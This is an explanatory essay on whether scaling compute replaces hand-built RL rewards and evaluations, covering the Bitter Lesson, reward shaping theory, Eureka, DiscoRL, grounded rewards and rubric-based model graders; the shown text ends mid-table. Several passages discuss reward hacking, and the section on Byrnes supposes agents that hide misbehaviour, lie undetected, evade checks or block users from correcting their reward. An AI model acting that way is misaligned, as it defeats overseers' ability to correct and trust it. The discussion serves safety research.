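# Whether scaling compute makes hand-built training rewards and evaluations obsolete

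## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A company that wants a language model to fix software bugs can train it by trial and error. Engineers take a code repository from a point in its history when some of its tests fail, give the model tools to read and edit the files, and let it try to fix the code. A program then runs the tests. If they pass, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make similar attempts more likely. Later the company measures progress on a separate set of bugs in the same form, such as the public test set SWE-bench Verified.

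People choose the bugs and write the tests in this arrangement, though nobody shows the model how to repair anything. Some of the tests failed before the repair and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. People also assembled the public test set and decided that a higher score on it would count as progress. Chris Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in this trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, quote a researcher's remark that many repairs may pass the same tests although some are better engineered than others. The tests therefore reflect someone's incomplete decision about what a good repair is.

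People disagree about which of these jobs more computing power ("compute") could take over. Some expect it to eventually take over all of them, because it has already surpassed comparable handwork in other parts of AI. Others expect it to make good bugs and good tests more valuable. Barber and Denain lean toward the second view. They write that without diverse, high-quality tasks, a developer who uses more compute for training risks wasting much of it.

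### Sutton's essay and its critics

The case for compute starts from Rich Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI concerned with learning by trial and error), looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually work best, by a large margin. He drew his evidence from four fields.

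In chess, most researchers had tried to encode how strong players understand a position. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied instead on massive search through possible continuations. Go followed the same course twenty years later, except that programs also played against themselves to learn to estimate which positions lead to a win. In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used detailed knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical models that used less of this knowledge and more computation beat them, and later neural networks used even less human knowledge. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks build in little beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and a few invariances.

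Sutton finds the same pattern in all four. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even obstruct it. The breakthrough comes when somebody scales up search and learning instead. He explains that the price of a unit of computation falls exponentially, but researchers treat their supply of it as fixed over the few years of a typical project, so human knowledge looks like the only way to do better. He grants that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but in practice working on one leaves less time for the other, and hand-coded knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale. He advises researchers to build in methods that can discover, rather than what people have already discovered. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview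 of 2026, he added that this does not rule out sophisticated algorithms, provided that they improve with more computation and not with more human input.

Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, is one critic who has gone back to the chess example. He points out that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, evaluated some 200 million positions a second using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. One feature concerned the value of a rook behind a pawn that is in a position to capture another pawn, and Deep Blue's designers thought it critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen therefore sees Deep Blue as a hybrid of computing power and human knowledge. He accepts that AlphaZero, a later program by the company DeepMind, supports Sutton, since it started from the rules alone and taught itself chess, Go and shogi. But he objects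 that the word "ultimately" gives no date, so a researcher who must choose a method for the next five or ten years learns little from it. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten an AlphaZero built with the computers of 1997. He also cites problems, such as factoring large integers, where human insight into algorithms has brought larger gains than faster hardware, and he ends by treating Sutton's lesson as a heuristic.

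The essay *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* uses a more recent chess example. Leela, a neural network given only the rules, played itself at enormous scale and became the strongest program in the world. The developers of Stockfish, a conventional engine with a very efficient search, then borrowed the technique, trained a network hundreds of times smaller than the top Leela model, and put it inside their search. Stockfish overtook Leela and now runs on a phone. This is good evidence against the idea that the larger model always wins. It is weaker evidence against Sutton, because the developers kept the search and replaced hand-written judgement of positions with learning, and search and learning are the two methods he recommends.

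Sutton claims less for the lesson than many who cite it. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems do research themselves. Sutton called it an empirical observation about one seventy-year period and said it need not hold for the next seventy.

For rewards and evaluations, a different limit matters more. Everyone in the chess dispute agrees on what winning is. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* makes the same point about Sutton's other fields: Go has a clear winner, and people can compare a machine's transcript with the written text and label most of the objects in a photograph. In each field, the measure of success existed before the methods competed, and in speech and vision people had produced much of it by hand, by writing transcripts and labels. Sutton's history is thus evidence about how a system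 should reach a goal, but it contains no case in which computation supplied the goal.

Sutton's lesson can still apply to rewards, because a reward can specify a method as well as a goal. A designer who gives a chess program points for capturing pieces has built a strategy into the reward, and the program may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. A reward given only for winning specifies just the goal. Sutton's history gives good reason to expect that hand-written strategy of this kind will lose out to computation, but much less reason to expect the same of the designer's choice of winning as the goal.

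### The vocabulary of training and testing

Reinforcement learning has few moving parts. A system, often called an agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, written π, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here R₁ to R_T are the rewards at successive steps of one attempt, and E is the average over many attempts. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. In the simplest bug-fixing setup, every reward is 0 until the last, which is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails, so J(π) is the probability of a passing repair. The formula does not restrict what the reward function may contain. When Patel asked what the reward of a general learning agent would be, Sutton answered that the reward function is arbitrary, and gave the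 examples of winning for a chess player and perhaps nuts for a squirrel.

For language models, Barber and Denain divide the apparatus as follows. A task is a prompt together with a grader, and the grader is whatever assigns the score. It may be a program that runs tests, a person, or another language model that follows a rubric, a written list of criteria. The environment is the software world in which the model works, with its files, its tools and the consequences of each action. It might be a code repository or a working imitation of a spreadsheet program, and one such imitation can hold hundreds of tasks. (Usage varies, and the older literature on reinforcement learning counts the reward function as part of the environment.)

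A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Training needs many rollouts of the same task because a common family of algorithms works by comparing them. If a model attempts to fix a bug 64 times and succeeds once, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the average score is 1/64, or about 0.016. The successful attempt is 0.984 above that average and each failure is 0.016 below it, so the algorithm shifts the model towards whatever the successful attempt did. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 73 per cent in 64 rollouts and 92 per cent in 128. A task's usefulness depends on the model attempting it, so a bug that was very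 useful for training last year's model may be useless for training this year's.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as code with unit tests or mathematics problems with known answers. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of RLVR to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems.

Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way, but developers can learn the reward from people instead. Raters compare two answers and say which is better, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model trains against those predictions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes this as separating the "What?" from the "How?": the user's feedback determines what the system should achieve, and the system learns how to achieve it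 through reinforcement learning.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards from such raters. A rater who approves a cake recipe by reading it judges it before anyone has baked the cake, and a system trained on such judgements cannot discover recipes that raters fail to appreciate. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which come from consequences: whether the eater liked the cake, how a student did in the exam, how strong a new material proved to be. Their proposal extends the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* from methods to rewards. They concede that this is difficult, because reinforcement learning's earlier triumphs came in closed problems with one precisely defined reward, while real problems have many that seem ill-defined.

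Within reinforcement learning, once the reward is fixed, Sutton's pattern does appear again. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a study of more than 400,000 hours of processor time, in which the average reward followed an S-shaped curve as training compute C grew:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the reward at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain has been reached, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted the later part. Some training methods that looked better at small budgets turned out worse at large ones, which the paper presents under the heading of the bitter lesson. R is the score the graders give on held-out tasks from the same source as the training tasks. Compute moves the model towards A,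 but the equation has no term for whether a high score means good work. A model can also raise its score without doing the work the score should measure, which is known as reward hacking.

An evaluation is a procedure for measuring what a system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of evaluation tasks with a scoring rule. Both need a prompt, a grader and often an environment. Training needs the same things, so one artefact can serve either purpose. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* describes the environments for both uses as the same sort of software package, with data, scoring rules and the code that runs the model. A technical guide from AI Engineer distinguishes an environment, a runner that carries out the attempts, a verifier that checks the results, and a learner that updates the model. Training uses the learner to change the model's weights based on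 the score, while evaluation omits the learner and uses the score only as a measurement. An employee of one company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

However, the same task should not be used both to train and to evaluate a model. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* separates a model's score on tasks like those it trained on from its score on a benchmark that people curated and kept out of training. The first score is easy to inflate and can differ sharply from the second. Each bug used for training is no longer available for a fair test, so a developer who generates more training tasks by machine still needs an independent set of tasks to find out whether the new ones helped.

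### Three meanings of "obsolete"

The claim that compute makes this handwork obsolete can mean that the work is *no longer needed*. This is true of Deep Blue's 8,000 features, because AlphaZero plays chess without them and neither a person nor a machine has to write them again. For the bug-fixing model, the equivalent would be successful training without any tests.

"Obsolete" can also mean that the work is *still needed but done by machines*. A model writes the tests, and perhaps picks the bugs too. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's and now his business partner, doubted in the conversation with Sequoia Capital that the training data developers now generate by machine has reached this point. If the engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the newer laboratories all went on holiday, he asked, who would generate it? Somebody has to decide which data are good. The interviewer Sonya Huang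 suggested using the loss curve, the running record of a model's errors, to decide. But somebody would still have to choose the data against which those errors are measured. Javed concluded that agents should learn from their own experience and build their own simulators. A company that sells hand-built environments could accept his premise that machine-generated data still depends on people, and conclude instead that its business is safe.

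Or the work may be *still needed from people but as a smaller share of the whole*. This claim is the easiest to establish and the easiest to misread. Suppose a laboratory spends 100 units on compute and 10 on hand-built tasks, and some years later spends 1,000 and 20. The share of handwork has dropped from 9 per cent to 2, but the laboratory buys twice as much of it as before and may depend on it more. Silver and Sutton's proposal fits this description. The user still states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and still reports how satisfied he or she is. A neural network turns this into a reward by combining measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and corrects the combination when the user is unhappy with the result. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning.

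## Which parts of a reward function computation can replace

A chess reward that pays for captured pieces as well as for winning mixes a hint with the goal. Let R be the reward for the goal itself, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and let F be whatever the designer adds along the way to help the program learn. Training then uses the sum

R′ = R + F

Researchers call adding F "reward shaping." They do it because an untrained agent acting at random may never earn a reward that is given only for success. Computation has already taken over much of the work of writing F, but much less of the work of writing R, partly because of the mathematics of shaping.

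### Hints that cannot change the goal

A poorly chosen F can make an agent learn the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to an example small enough to work by hand.

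Four positions lie in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. The rider loses 1 point for each step between positions and earns 100 for the step into the goal. To help the rider find the goal, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every step forward between positions. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the rider can gain a point forever by going forward and back. The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for every step back. This is equivalent to giving each position a height (0, 3, 6 and 9, with the goal also at 9) and making the bonus for each step equal to the change in height.

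| Route | Original reward | With 3 points per step forward | With the change in height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| The same detour 100 times, then to the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The naive bonus gives the worst route the highest score. Rewarding the change in height instead adds exactly 9 points to every route, so the ranking doesn't change.

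Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. They let the designer assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s of the environment, and define the shaping reward for a move from state s to state s′ as

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each reward count for a little less the later it comes. (The bicycle example used γ = 1.) The proof rests on a cancellation. Over an attempt of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

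[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever states come in between. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in the same state therefore has the same amount added to its return, so the best policy doesn't change.

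Shaping also leaves the best action in each state unchanged. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) explains that shaping changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop may earn shaping reward, so people overstate the result when they say that a loop earns none. With discounting, even a whole loop may earn some. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a six-step loop can earn up to about 0.06. But the agent gains nothing by it, because every other policy collects the same total shaping reward in the end.

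The guarantee holds only if every final state has zero potential. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows a final state to subtract its potential. The goal's 9 points did no harm in the bicycle task because an attempt could end only at the goal. If an attempt could also end in a crash with a potential of 200, the rider would earn the most reward by crashing. Time limits have a smaller effect. The navigation task stops after 324 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the amount left unsubtracted is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

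Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward for moves between states can make a wrong policy the best one in some environment if it lacks this form. A designer who uses another form therefore has to know enough about the particular environment to rule this out.

Potential-based shaping contains no information about what success is. In the navigation task, an attempt that ends in death collects the same discounted shaping reward as one that reaches the goal, and only the task reward R separates them. The learner could, in principle, work out for itself any information that the shaping does contain. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives none but starts with the potentials built into its estimates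 of Q. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state is the best total reward the agent can expect from there on, since this would leave almost nothing to learn.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use their computation to estimate that ideal potential. In one of the grid-world experiments that Klassen describes, the agent had to cross a square to the opposite corner, and each move went as intended with probability 0.8. The designers made a rough estimate by hand of the number of steps remaining, dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. A learner with enough experience would arrive at better estimates. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will get enough experience, because it covers only which policy is best, not how long a learner takes to find it.

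### What hand-written hints have been worth

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024), a workshop paper from Google DeepMind, recounts the case of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. OpenAI rewarded it with a weighted sum of signals from the game. People who knew Dota well chose the signals and weights at the start of the project, and the team adjusted them only a handful of times afterwards. OpenAI also trained an agent that was rewarded only for winning and penalized only for losing. It learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly levelled off in the middle of training, whereas the runs that used the weighted sum improved smoothly.

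DeepMind used no hand-built intermediate rewards for Go. AlphaGo received 0 for each move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and AlphaZero's reward also depended only on the game's result. A game of Go lasts a few hundred moves while a Dota match takes many thousands of decisions, so the final result is much weaker evidence about any single decision in Dota. AlphaZero also searched ahead at every move and trained its network to imitate what the search had found, so its move-by-move guidance came from computation.

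How much the Dota experts contributed depends on whether the win-only agent would eventually have caught up, which one comparison does not settle. If it would have, the experts only saved time. A tenfold saving matters a great deal to a team with a fixed budget, but on Sutton's argument it matters less every year as computation gets cheaper. If the agent would have stayed on its plateau, the experts supplied something that OpenAI could not have gotten by using ten times the compute.

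Sony AI's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo shows how a reward that looks like a hint about how to win can become the goal itself. Its designers rewarded progress around the track and penalised leaving the track or hitting a wall. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the progress reward without risking a collision. The designers then added a reward for overtaking. A car that finishes close behind the leader makes nearly as much progress as the winner, so more training on the original reward would have made the agent better at following.

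*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined how well people design reward functions. Of the 24 experienced practitioners surveyed, 92 per cent said they had used trial and error to design their most recent one. The researchers then built a setting where they could check the results of this trial and error against a known goal.

In the Hungry Thirsty test world, an agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The obvious choice is 1 whenever the agent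 is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

In the first experiments, which involved no people, the researchers generated 5,196 reward functions and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm. They ranked the reward functions by the true score of the resulting agents, changed one setting of the algorithm, and ranked them again. The two rankings barely agreed, scoring between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, the true score over a whole training run was between about 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at a discount factor of 0.8.

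Agreement was also weak when the researchers repeated the comparison with four different learning algorithms and 107 reward functions that experts had written. It ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 between pairs of algorithms. This makes the earlier result harder to attribute to an odd sample, though many of those 5,196 functions were combinations that nobody would write. One expert-written function averaged 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. For two of the four algorithms, the best expert-written function was the plain statement of the goal, with no shaping.

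The experts who wrote those rewards were 30 participants in a one-hour study, mostly doctoral students. A thorough course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify. Each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received a bonus. Any of the algorithms on offer could learn from the plain goal, yet 97 per cent of the participants shaped the reward anyway. Twenty-two participants tried more than one reward and settled on one that was sound in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with one of three standard algorithms. One participant moved from a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm to one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the participants had tuned the reward to one learner.

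Sixteen of the 30 also submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of food and water. Most participants set the numbers by judging how good each condition was. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. Each number looks defensible, but this participant, like the bicycle designer, overlooked that an agent adds up its rewards over time. The agent earns the most by staying at the water and drinking forever, because that gives 0.3 a step while a trip to the food risks the −1.

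Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, and the researchers could detect these failures only because they already knew the true score. They acknowledge that specifying such a score is a challenge in many real problems. The study does show that people are not especially good at shaping rewards even when the goal is clear, and that the rewards they design may lose their value when the algorithm changes. An automated reward search can be rerun for the new algorithm.

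### Letting a machine write the reward

Researchers have tried such searches since at least 2009, when Singh, Lewis and Barto compared many candidate rewards for an earlier version of Hungry Thirsty. The best one gave the agent 1.0 for being fed but thirsty and only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. A person ranking these conditions by how pleasant they are would score the second condition higher, yet this reward trained better agents. The method needs only a set of candidates, a way to train on each, and a score for comparing the results.

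Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea with a language model proposing the candidates. It works in a loop:

1. The language model, GPT-4, receives the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a one-sentence description of the task, such as spinning a pen in a robotic hand.
2. It writes a batch of different reward functions as computer code.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each of them in a fast simulator.
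4. A fixed measure of success, written by people, scores every trained policy.
5. The model receives the best reward function together with a written summary of its training, which lists how each term of the reward changed over time. It then drafts a new batch, and the loop repeats.

The model can use the summary to detect, for example, that one term never changed and so had no effect on what the policy learned, or that another grew so large that it outweighed the rest. Across 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards beat human experts' on 83 per cent, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The comparison if anything favoured the experts, because Ma and colleagues kept algorithm settings that others had tuned for the experts' rewards. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that this put Eureka at a considerable disadvantage.

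Eureka is good evidence that a machine can shape rewards. People still supplied the simulator, the task description and, most importantly, the measure of success in step 4. The loop uses that measure to separate good rewards from bad ones. If it had scored only how fast the pen moved, the search would have found rewards that made the pen move quickly. The loop also requires thousands of attempts, which are practical in a simulator but not in a hospital or a school.

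Two recent papers return to the 1999 theorem. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that processes both images and text to help construct the potential Φ, and adds the resulting shaping to the original reward. The theorem holds for any potential, even a mistaken one or one that changes during training. The model's estimate of how close a state is to the goal can therefore be wrong, and developers can correct it partway through, without changing which policy is best, although a bad estimate makes training take longer. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) takes a similar approach for robots that handle objects. It trains a general model to produce rewards for each step of a task, adds them as differences of potential, and proves by the same cancellation that the robot's optimal policy does not change.

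Eureka's language model writes the whole reward, so it may change the goal without anyone noticing until someone checks the success measure. Potential-based methods avoid this risk by keeping the original reward R intact, but they depend entirely on R being right.

DiscoRL goes further and replaces the learning algorithm itself. Every reinforcement learning algorithm has an update rule, which determines how a system should change in response to rewards, and until recently researchers worked these rules out by hand. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network as the update rule. Many agents play many different games, and each produces a policy and extra predictions to which the researchers assign no meaning. The rule network computes targets from these outputs and the rewards, and the agents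 adjust their outputs towards the targets. The researchers then measure whether the adjustment raised the agents' rewards and use the result to improve the rule network.

The rule discovered using 57 Atari games outperformed established hand-designed rules on those games, and it also performed well on sets of games not used to discover it. This is a clear case of Sutton's lesson, because the predictions had no preset meaning and the search could turn them into whatever proved useful, including quantities like the value estimates that researchers had invented earlier. But the search needed a way to judge which rules were better, and it used the games' scores, which designers had defined long ago for human players.

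### Who chooses the goal

Mathewson wants to apply the bitter lesson to reward design and asks researchers to stop writing reward functions by hand. He considers whether evolution or some other search could produce them instead, but finds that the search would also need a criterion, and somebody would have to say where that criterion comes from. Even defining a win in Go required a decision, because rule sets disagree in rare cases about who has won, and DeepMind had to adopt one that a computer could apply to any final position. Mathewson expects that rewards will continue to come from people, and proposes better ways of learning them from people's judgements.

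Silver and Sutton are more optimistic, because they think the world already contains plenty of grounded rewards, such as profit, error rates, energy use and atmospheric carbon dioxide. They cite an argument that pursuing even one such signal well enough in a complex environment might produce broad intelligence. They concede that this would not yet give people an assistant they can direct towards their own goals, so they let user feedback adjust the mixture of measurements.

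The scheme therefore optimises at two levels. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current mixture. At the upper level, the system adjusts the mixture's weights to increase the satisfaction users report. If someone learning Spanish passes exams but complains that they still can't hold a conversation, the system shifts weight from exam results to other parts of the mixture.

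This lets computation do part of the work of specifying the goal, since nobody has to write down which mixture of measurements stands for fitness or fluency. However, it does not remove the human choice. Silver and Sutton note that one could also regard the user's feedback as the agent's single overall objective, and the combination of measurements as a tool for reaching it. On that reading, the designers have chosen reported satisfaction as the goal, and the measurements play much the same role as shaping.

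Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, rejects the scheme. He starts from the undisputed point that a program like AlphaZero becomes superb at winning if it receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the programmers swap the two numbers by mistake, the same code and computers will produce a program that is superb at losing. The training process cannot detect the mistake because the reward is its only standard, so more compute makes the program better at whichever game the reward defines.

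The swap would be obvious in a board game, but it is harder to notice in Byrnes's second example. Suppose that developers want an honest system and penalise it for lying. They can only penalise the lies they detect, so their rule actually penalises being caught. A penalty for lying and a penalty for being caught agree on every detected lie, but they differ on undetected lies, where the reward favours the liar. More data of the same kind does not help, because each undetected lie is recorded as honest behaviour.

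Byrnes argues that if a system searches for the best weights on a hundred measurements, every available combination would reward a sufficiently capable agent for something terrible. An agent whose reward depends on a user's heart rate and daily steps, for example, would do very well by forcing the user to exercise. He guesses that a good reward function exists, since humans run on something like one and some of them are kind. But he claims that nobody has written one down, and that searching harder among combinations of these measurements will not find it.

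Silver and Sutton discuss the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips because its reward counts paperclips. They say their agent's reward could change as soon as people showed concern, long before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them, and they admit that neither process guarantees a perfect result.

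Byrnes agrees that this is how developers work now. They train an agent, see it do something silly, fix the reward and train it again, and he expects this method to keep producing impressive results for some time. He thinks it fails once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the fix. Such an agent would do better under its current reward by hiding the behaviour or preventing the user from changing the reward. The forced exerciser's complaint corrects the reward only if the agent lets the complaint through. This prediction is about agents that learn mainly from reward and act over long periods. Byrnes says it does not describe today's language models, which take most of their behaviour from human text.

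One reply to Byrnes is that models that cheat on their tasks are less useful, so developers may have to solve the problem to make further progress, and would then have the solution for safety too. Byrnes accepted much of this in 2025, and expected AI companies to get rid of the flagrant lying and cheating of that year's models without any new ideas. But he doubts that the same fixes would hold for more capable agents. Another participant in the exchange agreed, arguing that developers can patch the situations they test, but failures will still occur in rarer and more extreme ones.

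Another reply is that a trained system does not necessarily pursue its reward, just as many people refuse an addictive drug even though they know their brains would reward them for taking it. A system pursues what training made it value, so a flawed reward might still produce a decent agent. Byrnes uses the same drug example but is less reassured by it. He sees no reason why a mismatch between the agent's aims and the reward should cancel out a mismatch between the reward and what people want.

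Someone has also suggested to him that a simulation with many interacting agents could search for rewards that make them cooperate, much as Eureka searches for rewards that make robots succeed. He replied that the search would help set the strength of different motives, which nobody can predict from theory, but only if theory first supplied a family of rewards that included some good ones. Even then, agents that learned to be considerate to each other in a simulation might be indifferent to people outside it. Eureka's success measure was easy to write because everyone can see whether a pen is spinning, but nobody has a program that measures how considerate an agent is.

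Computation could help most with the example of the undetected lie. Lies are rewarded only where detection fails, so better detection narrows the difference between rewarding honesty and rewarding not getting caught. Byrnes thinks reward functions may have to depend on what happens inside the system as well as on its behavior. He believes human social instincts work this way when people feel ashamed of things nobody saw. A developer could also use compute to run a second model that checks the first one's statements. Both methods improve the measurement behind R, but the system being trained could learn to evade either one.

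## Using models as graders

Developers already use one model to check another's work during training, mostly where nobody can write a program to do it. They have good reasons to prefer a program when one is adequate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero on two hand-written rules. One was the usual RLVR check for a correct result, and the other checked that the model had marked off its reasoning in the required format. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

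DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score this reasoning because it had found that large-scale training makes such graders vulnerable to reward hacking, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the process. But neither rule can measure the quality of a reply to a worried patient. For general questions, DeepSeek therefore also trained the later model, R1, against learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

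A model grader writes a verdict, and a program extracts a number from it to use as the reward. A developer can put more compute into the verdict by using a larger grader, letting it reason for longer, or combining many verdicts.

Taking the majority of a grader's verdicts reduces random error, but it helps only if the grader is right more often than it is wrong. Suppose the grader has to pick the better of two answers, and each verdict is independently right 60 per cent of the time. A majority of 9 verdicts is then right about 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of 65 about 95 per cent. But if a misconception makes the grader right only 40 per cent of the time on some question, more votes reinforce this systematic error, and a majority of 65 is wrong about 95 per cent of the time.

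### Grading against written criteria

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of written principles to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. People wrote a short list of general principles about harmful behaviour, and a language model used them to judge which of two answers was less harmful, so people no longer had to compare every pair.

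A rubric is more specific, since it can list what a good answer to one particular question should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions:

1. A stronger model receives a question and a reference answer. It writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
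2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A grader, GPT-4o-mini, checks each answer against the rubric and gives it a score.
4. The training algorithm compares the 16 scores and makes answers like the better ones more likely.

One way to calculate the score is to check each criterion separately and take a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

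Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion, such as "the final answer matches the known answer," this reduces to the RLVR reward.

A rubric's weights can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. One question in the medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, correcting the whole deficit would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky. Three of the rubric's criteria, shortened here but with their published weights, can be used to grade two invented answers. Answer A gives only the right dose. Answer B works carefully through the calculation but recommends giving all 780 mEq in the first four hours.

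| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation of the full 780 mEq | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 5/11 = 0.45 | 6/11 = 0.55 |

The dangerous answer scores higher, even though the safe dose has the largest weight. Raising that weight from 5 to 7 reverses the ranking, giving A 7/13 = 0.54 and B 6/13 = 0.46. An essential criterion must be worth more points than an answer can earn while failing it, and a designer who sets the weights one at a time can easily overlook this. The full rubric may not have this flaw, because it has four more criteria, including 4 points for explaining why the first dose should be partial.

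Gunjal and colleagues also gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark from 1 to 10, which worked better than the weighted sum. This may be because the grader can give a low mark to an answer with a dangerous dose even if its arithmetic is good, but the experiment did not test this. The labels for importance mattered little on average. A model trained without them scored 38.8 per cent on a health test, against 37.2 per cent with them. Cutting the rubrics down to their essential criteria mattered more and lowered the score to 34.9 per cent.

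The same researchers compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by models. They trained on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall mark, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
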